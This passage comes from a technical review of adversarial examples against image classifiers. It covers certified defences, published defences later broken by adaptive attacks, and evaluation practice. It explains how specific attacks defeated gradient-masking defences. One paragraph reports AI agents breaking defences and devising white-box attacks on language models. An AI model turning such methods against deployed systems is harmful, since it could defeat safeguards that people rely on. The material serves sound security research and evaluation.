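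Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied these effects systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect training images, their main formula reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

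where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks and more images shrink the two fractions. Nothing shrinks $E$, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

The fits implied that the previous leader had used too large a network for its amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters beat that leader, which had 267 million, by about one point using the same training compute. A larger network trained with more compute reached 73.71%, which leads RobustBench. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, although the image generators had been trained on real ones.

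The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes flawless generated images, so the exponent could easily be wrong. Their conclusion that scale alone is impractical is safer, since it would hold even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude.

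They also looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. For 727 of these images, at most one of the four chose the original class, and no person did so with high confidence. Some of these images had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class.

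If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but the human sample was tiny, and an attack on a different network would have produced different images. Regardless, some of the "errors" in this benchmark are images that no longer match their labels. Excluding the 727 images raises the leading network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

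### What adversarial training costs

Multi-step attacks slow training roughly tenfold, and the leading CIFAR-10 network needed its $10^{21}$ operations just for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

The protection also weakens quickly outside the conditions of training. Larger perturbation budgets are hard to defend against, even for networks trained on them. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a small network with ten-step training kept 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

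Training on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples gives only limited protection under other distances, as Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018. Training only on small $L_\infty$ perturbations leaves out examples in which a few pixels change by a large amount. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network also resisted $L_2$ attacks well. However, Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found the same network highly susceptible to $L_2$ and $L_0$ perturbations, and not much better than simply rounding each pixel to black or white.

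*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 networks when each is scored by its worst result across several distance measures. It credits one leaderboard entry to the wrong team, so the figure needs confirmation, but the direction of the gap agrees with the older evidence.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks to measure how much defending a network reduces its clean accuracy. The table gives the average drop relative to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

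| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 |

About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points. The comparison may also understate the loss from adversarial training, because many of the robust networks trained on millions of generated images that the ordinary ones did not have. The best robust networks lose less than the average ones. The leading one on CIFAR-10 scores 93.68%, within about three points of the score of a comparable ordinary WideResNet.

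Making a network more robust may also make its training data less private. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attacks that reconstruct the faces on which a recognition network trained. Across several privacy defences, the networks that leaked less were also easier to fool with adversarial examples. Reversing adversarial training cut the success rate of reconstruction from 84% to 6.5%. This is direct evidence that making a network less robust can protect its training data, but less direct evidence that making one more robust exposes the data.

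### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some problems no training method could make a model robust without losing accuracy. In their example, an image is either a cat ($y = +1$) or a dog ($y = -1$). One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Thousands of weak features each equal a tiny number $\eta y$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

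With $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the sum of 10,000 of them averages 300 for cats and −300 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount, which makes a cat's weak features look like a dog's. The classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

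To do better than 95%, a classifier has to overrule the strong feature whenever the weak ones contradict it, and the attacker can manufacture that contradiction. If the strong feature is right with probability $q$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy $1 - \gamma$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\gamma$$

With $q = 0.95$, a classifier that gets 99% of clean images right can get at most 19% right under attack. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

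The proof assumes that the attacker can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this on real images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in $L_\infty$ distance, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Any image within that budget of a dog in the dataset is therefore at least 0.18 away from every cat in it. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class by this distance would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images.

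Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods, which either fail to make the classifier smooth enough around the images or generalise poorly to new ones. They improved generalisation by adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

Their argument proves that a suitable classifier exists for a given set of images, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples. A classifier that memorises distances to known images can still be wrong about new ones. The claim that classes are separated also appears to fail for about 7% of the test set, because a perturbation of 8/255 was enough to remove or replace the class that people saw in the 727 images from the human study.

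The results with generated images support Yang and colleagues' view of the size of the trade-off. Extra data raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each for Wu and colleagues, which should not have happened if the trade-off were mostly inherent. They also varied a setting in their training loss that is meant to trade clean accuracy for robustness. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but most of the loss in early networks was avoidable.

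### Randomised smoothing

All the figures so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a lower bound for almost any classifier, provided it still works on noisy images. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

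$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose the original classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who moves the image by a perturbation of $L_2$ length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. How far can the share fall? The worst case is a classifier that outputs "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, because no other region with the same share loses more when the cloud moves. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) In that case the new share is

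$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The share stays above one half, so that "cat" still wins, as long as

$$r < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.326$. An attack of length 1 could reduce the share of "cat" to 63% at worst, which is still a majority. The guarantee is tight, since an attack slightly longer than 1.16 would succeed against a classifier with exactly that flat boundary.

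The proof says nothing about gradients, so masking is irrelevant. It also does not require $f$ to be robust.

The defender cannot compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate a lower bound from a sample. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that this makes the guarantee probabilistic. With an allowed error rate of 0.1%, a defender needs at least 688 noisy copies to establish a bound of 0.99, even if every copy gets the same label. Doubling the radius to 2.33 at the same noise level would take about four million copies. More noise increases the radius in proportion, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

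Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with an $L_2$ length below 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. DiffPure uses much the same components, but here the defender knows the distribution of the noise and counts votes, which makes a proof possible. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, certified over 70% at the same distance. Wu and colleagues report a best measured accuracy of 86.06% at that distance. The two numbers come from different networks, so the true accuracy of either network need not lie between them.

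### Bound propagation

A deterministic certificate needs no sampling. The defender starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and works out, layer by layer, the range each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the label. The calculation by Szegedy and colleagues in the first section, which multiplied together the stretch of each layer, was a crude version of this.

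Ranges tend to come out too wide. Suppose a network has two inputs, both 0.5, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1,\, 0), \qquad m = 0.3 - h_1 - h_2$$

The label is correct while $m$ is positive. With a budget of 0.1, each input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each range from 0 to 0.2. Setting both to 0.2 gives the bound $m \ge 0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$, so the certificate fails. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ can never both be positive, so $m$ is at least 0.1 and no adversarial example exists within the budget.

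A tighter method would treat the cases $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately and prove the network robust. In a deep network, the number of such cases can double with every neuron. Defenders therefore train networks to keep the simple bounds tight, which lowers accuracy. De Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, with clean accuracy of about 80%, and about 35% at 8/255, with clean accuracy of about 53%. At 8/255, the certified figure is less than half the 73.71% that adversarial training keeps under AutoAttack.

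Smoothing scales better because it only needs to run the network, not analyse its layers. According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 it was the only certified method that had been made to work on ImageNet. But it needs thousands of runs per image, and its certificates can be wrong with a small probability chosen in advance.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that the prediction for one input stays the same under every perturbation up to a given size, measured by a given distance. Each new image needs its own certificate. Researchers report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is both correct and certified, because a certified prediction can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, for example, found adversarial examples whose whole neighbourhood the smoothed network provably mislabels.

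The choice of distance measure matters as much as the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only an $L_2$ ball, and that researchers have designed other noise distributions for other shapes. An $L_2$ guarantee implies only a weak $L_\infty$ guarantee. If each of $d$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the $L_2$ length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an $L_\infty$ change of only 0.0013, a third of one brightness level.

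The certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius. Small rotations, changes in lighting and stickers on the object can all exceed it in $L_2$ distance while leaving the picture easy to recognise. Even the radius of 1.16 in the example above does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of 1.73.

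## Why did new defences keep being broken?

Most of the defences described so far lost most of their measured robustness under adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. Three reviews tested batches of published defences this way.

| Review | Defences tested | Share already tested with adaptive attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | Close to none | All 10 bypassed |
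| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 from the ICLR conference | About a third | 7 relied on obfuscated gradients; 6 of those fell completely and 1 partly |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020 | 13 from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Nearly all | All 13 circumvented |

Inventors of defences evidently took the criticism seriously, since adaptive tests went from rare to normal in three years. Their defences kept failing anyway.

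The 2018 review covered every ICLR paper that year that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so its tally is a full count of that group. It left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry picked the thirteen defences in their 2020 study to illustrate different ideas. They reported on every defence they picked, so they did not hide any failed attacks, but thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defences could be broken. "Nearly all" in the third column also slightly overstates the share, since by their own case descriptions three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive analysis.

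### Four mistakes from 2020

Tramèr's team needed only existing techniques. In each case they found a mistake in the original test and corrected it, usually by using a simpler attack than the inventors had tried. Four of the defences show the main kinds of mistake.

Some defences were tested with attacks that stopped too early. Pang and colleagues, for example, trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten such steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget only if they all go in the same direction. PGD also starts from a random point, which can be almost twenty steps from the far edge.

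Tramèr's team tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. Their last attack was different. It starts from a badly distorted image that the system already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating it a few times brought accuracy to 0%. Pang and colleagues had run many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

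**Attacking only part of the defence.** Roth and colleagues built a detector on the idea that adversarial examples are less stable than clean images when someone adds random noise $n$. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ is any other class, the detector computes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_n\big[z_i(x+n) - z_y(x+n)\big]}_{\text{unstable under noise}} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{confident without noise}}$$

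and rejects the image if the sum is too high for any $i$. Suppose the predicted class of a clean image leads by 10 logits, and by 9 with noise. The sum is −9 + 10 = 1. PGD tends to make the classifier wildly overconfident, so its images might lead by 40, and by 25 with noise, for a sum of 15.

The original test combined PGD with averaging over the noise (EOT). This reduces the first term but not the overconfidence in the second. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

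Tramèr's team instead took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and altered $x$ until its logits matched, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

An image with ordinary logits has ordinary confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and took more computation. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, which is below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

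**Optimising the wrong thing.** Yin and colleagues combined a classifier with ten detectors, one per class. If the classifier answers "dog", the dog detector has to accept the image. Their adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then maximised

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $h_i$ is the score of the detector for class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. Say the image is a cat, the classifier now answers "dog", and a detector accepts anything above 3. The dog detector gives 1 and the frog detector gives 2. The attack pushes up the larger of the two and might raise the frog score to 5. By its own measure the attack has done very well, but the system still rejects the image because the dog score is still 1.

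Tramèr's team solved this by choosing one wrong class at a time, fooling the classifier into predicting it, and then raising only the matching detector's score. Trying all nine wrong classes for each image reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. The team had expected this defence to survive because its design was simple and its inventors seemed to have done everything right. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they think the remaining robustness is probably real.

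**Faulty code.** Verma and Swami assigned each class a string of bits and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the predicted bits. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. To compute the attacker's loss, their code passed each network's output through a sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 when its input exceeds about 17, which makes its gradient zero.

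Tramèr's team removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and used Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. Trying every target class five times cut it to below 5%. A graph in the original paper had shown nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which was a warning sign because that budget is enough to turn every image grey. Verma and Swami had read the graph as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

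The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the thirteen defences, at a budget of about 8/255 unless otherwise stated. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images before classifying it, and ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image.

| Defence | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of diverse networks (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
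| Classifier with a detector per class | 30% | 11% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup Inference on a robustly trained network | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The partial robustness of Mixup Inference and ME-Net came from how their networks were trained. The network behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% with no mixing at all. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the network that ME-Net used, so adding ME-Net reduced its robustness. k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. The probable reason is that the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

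Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied to Tramèr's team and confirmed that its attacks worked. Tramèr's team suspect that designers often copied an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited their own. Papers about attacks may have encouraged this by describing only the final, successful attack and not how it was developed.

### Sabre

Papers with basic errors were still passing peer review four years later. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on Sabre, which filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, from 29% to 11%.

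Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the paper's own graphs ruled this out. One showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy on ten classes. On a set of speech recordings, Sabre was 83.57% accurate without an attack and 95.68% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. The year before, the conference had accepted a defence with even stranger figures. Its inventors claimed that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a budget of 2.5, although pixel values only went up to 1.

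The companion paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), describes how Carlini broke Sabre by changing one line of its code. Diallo and Patras accepted that the change reduced robust accuracy to 0% and released a modified version, which he also broke. This happened four times in all.

| Release | What protected it | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
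| Original | BPDA around a filter that was already differentiable | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | Rounding, with a gradient that points backwards | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Unexplained; PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The original release already had a good gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a bad one.

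The second release is the oddest of the four. It rounds with a home-made function that is meant to be differentiable. For a value $v$ (the pixel value after scaling) and a small constant $c$, the code works out to

$$r(v) = \lfloor v \rfloor - c\,v + (0 \text{ or } 1)$$

where the last term decides whether to round up. Between jumps, the only part that varies is $-cv$, so the slope is $-c$. However small $c$ is, every step of PGD then moves the pixel the wrong way. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

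Two of the four results need a caveat. He had to train the CIFAR-10 network for the second release himself, because Diallo and Patras had not provided one. He could not explain why reversing the steps broke the fourth release, and Diallo and Patras did not check the adversarial examples he sent them. They had also told him that rounding was a necessary part of the defence, and later that the original experiments had not used it.

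In their written reply, which Carlini printed in full, they defend the original evaluation. They argue that accuracy rose under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and so also removes noise that was in the clean inputs. That may be how the filter works, but the test is still flawed, because if accuracy is lower without an attack, leaving the input alone is a better attack than the ones they ran. On the budget of 0.5, they accept the theoretical objection but say that an attack might not find such perturbations. However, that budget lets an attacker turn any image into a solid grey square, which requires no search.

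The reply also shows that Diallo and Patras had misunderstood the term "adaptive attack", which may be a common mistake. They took it to mean picking the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered designing a new attack against Sabre to be outside the scope of the paper.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In a more serious attempt the same year, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) aimed to make a classifier's errors resemble human ones. The system makes copies of the image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each, and feeds the stack to one network. It then takes separate predictions from many of the network's layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack changes the final output from "dog" to "car", the features in earlier layers often still indicate "dog".

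An average of these predictions would be easy to manipulate. If three layers give "car" scores of 9, 1 and 0, the average is 3.3, and an attacker can raise it by changing the score from only one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, CrossMax, instead normalises the scores and takes, for each class, the middle score or one a few places from the top. In this example the second-highest score is 1, and raising the 9 does not change it.

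Without adversarial training, they reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With a little adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, which would have been records. They also showed that attacks on the system changed images in recognisable ways, as earlier researchers had seen with networks that really were robust. For example, an image optimised to be classified as a cat grew cat-like features.

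Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. CrossMax passes a gradient through very few layers at a time, and those layers change as the attack changes the scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real system. The table gives accuracy at 8/255. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

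| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transferred from the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the better of this attack and another for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by about six points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. They do not cover the larger models behind the 72% figure, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those.

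The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) traced the error to a bug in the attack, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The largest change therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake and thanked Fort in the corrected paper.

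Fort also argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. He tested a stronger version than the one Zhang's team had attacked, using an attack that stayed within the budget, and measured over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls that figure preliminary. It is also an upper bound, because he was attacking his own defence and nobody else has tried to lower the figure. Even if it holds, it is less than half of the original 48%.

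He also disputes what should count as a failure. He showed an audience two images that his attack had altered, a house that the system now labelled "road" and a sea labelled "mountain", and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people chose the same label as the system. The point is fair in principle, and the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues found the same thing for several hundred images. But we cannot tell from two hand-picked images how often this happens with this defence. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations in their own adversarial examples made sense to a person. They conclude that recognisable perturbations do not guarantee robustness, and cite ME-Net as an earlier case.

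### One success against any number of failures

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry behind all of these episodes. An attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no way exists. For a single image $x$, robustness means that

$$c(x') = c^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A single counterexample disproves a claim of robustness, but confirming the claim by testing every allowed image is infeasible. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about $10^{3780}$ different images. An attack with 1,000 steps and 100 restarts tests at most 100,000 of them.

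Failed attacks therefore never prove that a defence is robust, but they are some evidence. PGD-trained networks have kept most of their measured accuracy through eight years of attacks, which is a good reason to trust them. A failed attack is stronger evidence if it would probably have succeeded against a weak defence, and an attack chosen before the defence existed may have had no chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the pixel values stops unmodified PGD.

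Honest researchers may keep producing broken defences because of how they choose between designs. Someone who tries many designs and keeps the one that scores best against a fixed set of attacks is selecting for whatever makes those attacks fail. Robustness would do that, but so would a zero gradient, a noisy gradient or a bug, all of which are much easier to produce. A bug that weakens the attack looks like a successful defence, whereas one that strengthens the attack makes the good result disappear.

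A claim that an attack succeeded can also be wrong, as the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues showed, but it is much easier to check. Anyone with the adversarial images can measure the largest change and run the classifier on them. Zhang and colleagues now save the images and use a separate program to test them against the original photographs.

The way research is reviewed and rewarded adds to the problem. According to Carlini, reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement, and people outside the speciality underestimate how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. Researchers have little incentive to check a published defence, because the field does not usually regard breaking just one as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to break eight or ten at once, and many defences probably remain unbroken because nobody has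 tried. Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a defence from a top security conference before he does.

### Are white-box attackers realistic?

Nearly all of these breaks assume an attacker who has the network's weights. Researchers who propose defences often reply that real attackers don't have them, and that a defence could fail this white-box test and still be useful in practice.

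Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and Nguyen tested this directly in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). They attacked nine recent defences, four of which Tramèr's team had also broken, without using the models' weights. Their main attack is a version of Papernot and colleagues' substitute-model attack in which the attacker starts with some or all of the original training images.

Even when attackers could not see the model's weights, seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with having no defence on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

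Two of the defences did better than that, and even an improvement of, say, 20% might be worth having if it has few drawbacks. The result also rests on the strong assumption that the attacker has the whole training set. Mahmood and colleagues recognised this and repeated the attack with 75%, 50%, 25% and 1% of the data to see how the amount affected each defence. A defender who can keep both the weights and the training data private would face a weaker attacker than the one in the headline result.

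They also warn that white-box robustness does not imply black-box robustness. This holds for measured robustness when gradients are masked, but not for actual robustness, because a white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack. Carlini made the same point to Diallo and Patras, who had excluded gradient-free attacks from Sabre's threat model.

The defenders' reply is reasonable if the system keeps its network secret and the inventors claim only black-box robustness, which they test with attacks designed for that setting. For most of the defences in this section, the inventors claimed white-box robustness, so the reply changes their claim after the fact.

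### Can a language model do the attacking?

Tramèr's team concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy had worked on all the defences. AutoAttack had also been run on four of them, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while the team's own attacks succeeded completely.

Two members of that team later helped build a test of whether language models could break defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give an AI agent the paper and code for a defence and ask for adversarial images that defeat it. Scoring is simple because a program can count how many of the images fool the defended classifier.

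Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of that code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified implementations from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which reimplements published defences in readable code. The table gives the share of defences that the agents broke.

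| Agent | Simplified code | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models performed almost equally well on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real implementations as the other. Since the simplified set also consists of published ideas, this suggests that the agents' main difficulty was working with messy code rather than thinking of an attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets contain different defences.

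The scores could overstate or understate the models' ability. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so a model might have seen them during training. But when Carlini and colleagues gave the earlier agents the relevant attack paper, it did not help much. Some implementations may also be weaker than their inventors intended, so breaking one in the benchmark does not necessarily refute the original paper. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence.

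The 2020 claim was therefore too strong as a prediction about attacks. It holds for fixed programs like AutoAttack, which left "Ensemble everything everywhere" with 61.8% accuracy when the true figure was 11% or less. But an agent can sometimes break a defence by reading the paper, inspecting the code and designing an attack to match, which Tramèr's team said only people could do. Their claim holds up better as a warning about evaluation, because they also wrote that no automated tool could assess a defence comprehensively. The best combination of agents failed to break 63% of the real implementations, which is very weak evidence that any of those defences is robust.

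## How should robustness be evaluated?

The best evidence for a defence is a serious attempt by its own inventors to break it. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and eight other researchers, most of whom had built or broken defences themselves, wrote a guide to doing this, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Their advice and the diagnostic checks that Athalye and colleagues had published a year earlier together amount to a procedure.

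1. State the threat model.
2. Turn it into a claim that an experiment could refute.
3. Run standard attacks until more computation stops helping.
4. Check the results for signs of gradient masking.
5. Design an attack against this particular defence, and test the attack itself.
6. Count the results image by image, and release the code and weights.

Carlini and his co-authors open the guide's checklist by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly, and they call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and PGD training, one of the strongest defences known, does not satisfy them all.

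### A claim that someone could refute

A robustness claim that puts no limits on the attacker is trivially false, because the attacker could replace the photograph or tamper with the network's weights. If the limits are vague, as in "Our method improves robustness", no experiment can contradict the claim. A testable claim would be that a CIFAR-10 network keeps at least 50% accuracy under every $L_\infty$ perturbation of up to 8/255, even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence. An attack within these limits that reduced accuracy to 49% would refute it.

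The claim can also concern distance instead of accuracy. The quantity is then the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' :\, c(x') \neq y} D(x, x')\Big]$$

A weak attack overestimates this distance, just as it overestimates robust accuracy.

Carlini and his co-authors allow a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace when it leaks and an attacker who queries the system cannot work it out. Fresh random noise in each run meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

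To refute a robustness claim, an attack must stay within the limits the claim states. Suppose a defence claims robustness to perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 1.5. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ length of about 5.5, so an attack that does this does not refute the claim, though it may reveal a practical weakness.

Adversarial testing is also useful to developers who have no attacker in mind and just want a system that rarely fails. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one directly.

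Whatever the claim, the evaluation should include clean accuracy. If the system can reject inputs, the evaluation should also include a curve showing how many legitimate images the detector rejects at each setting. Without that curve, a detector could appear effective because it catches every attack, even if it does so by rejecting nearly everything.

### Standard attacks, run until they stop improving

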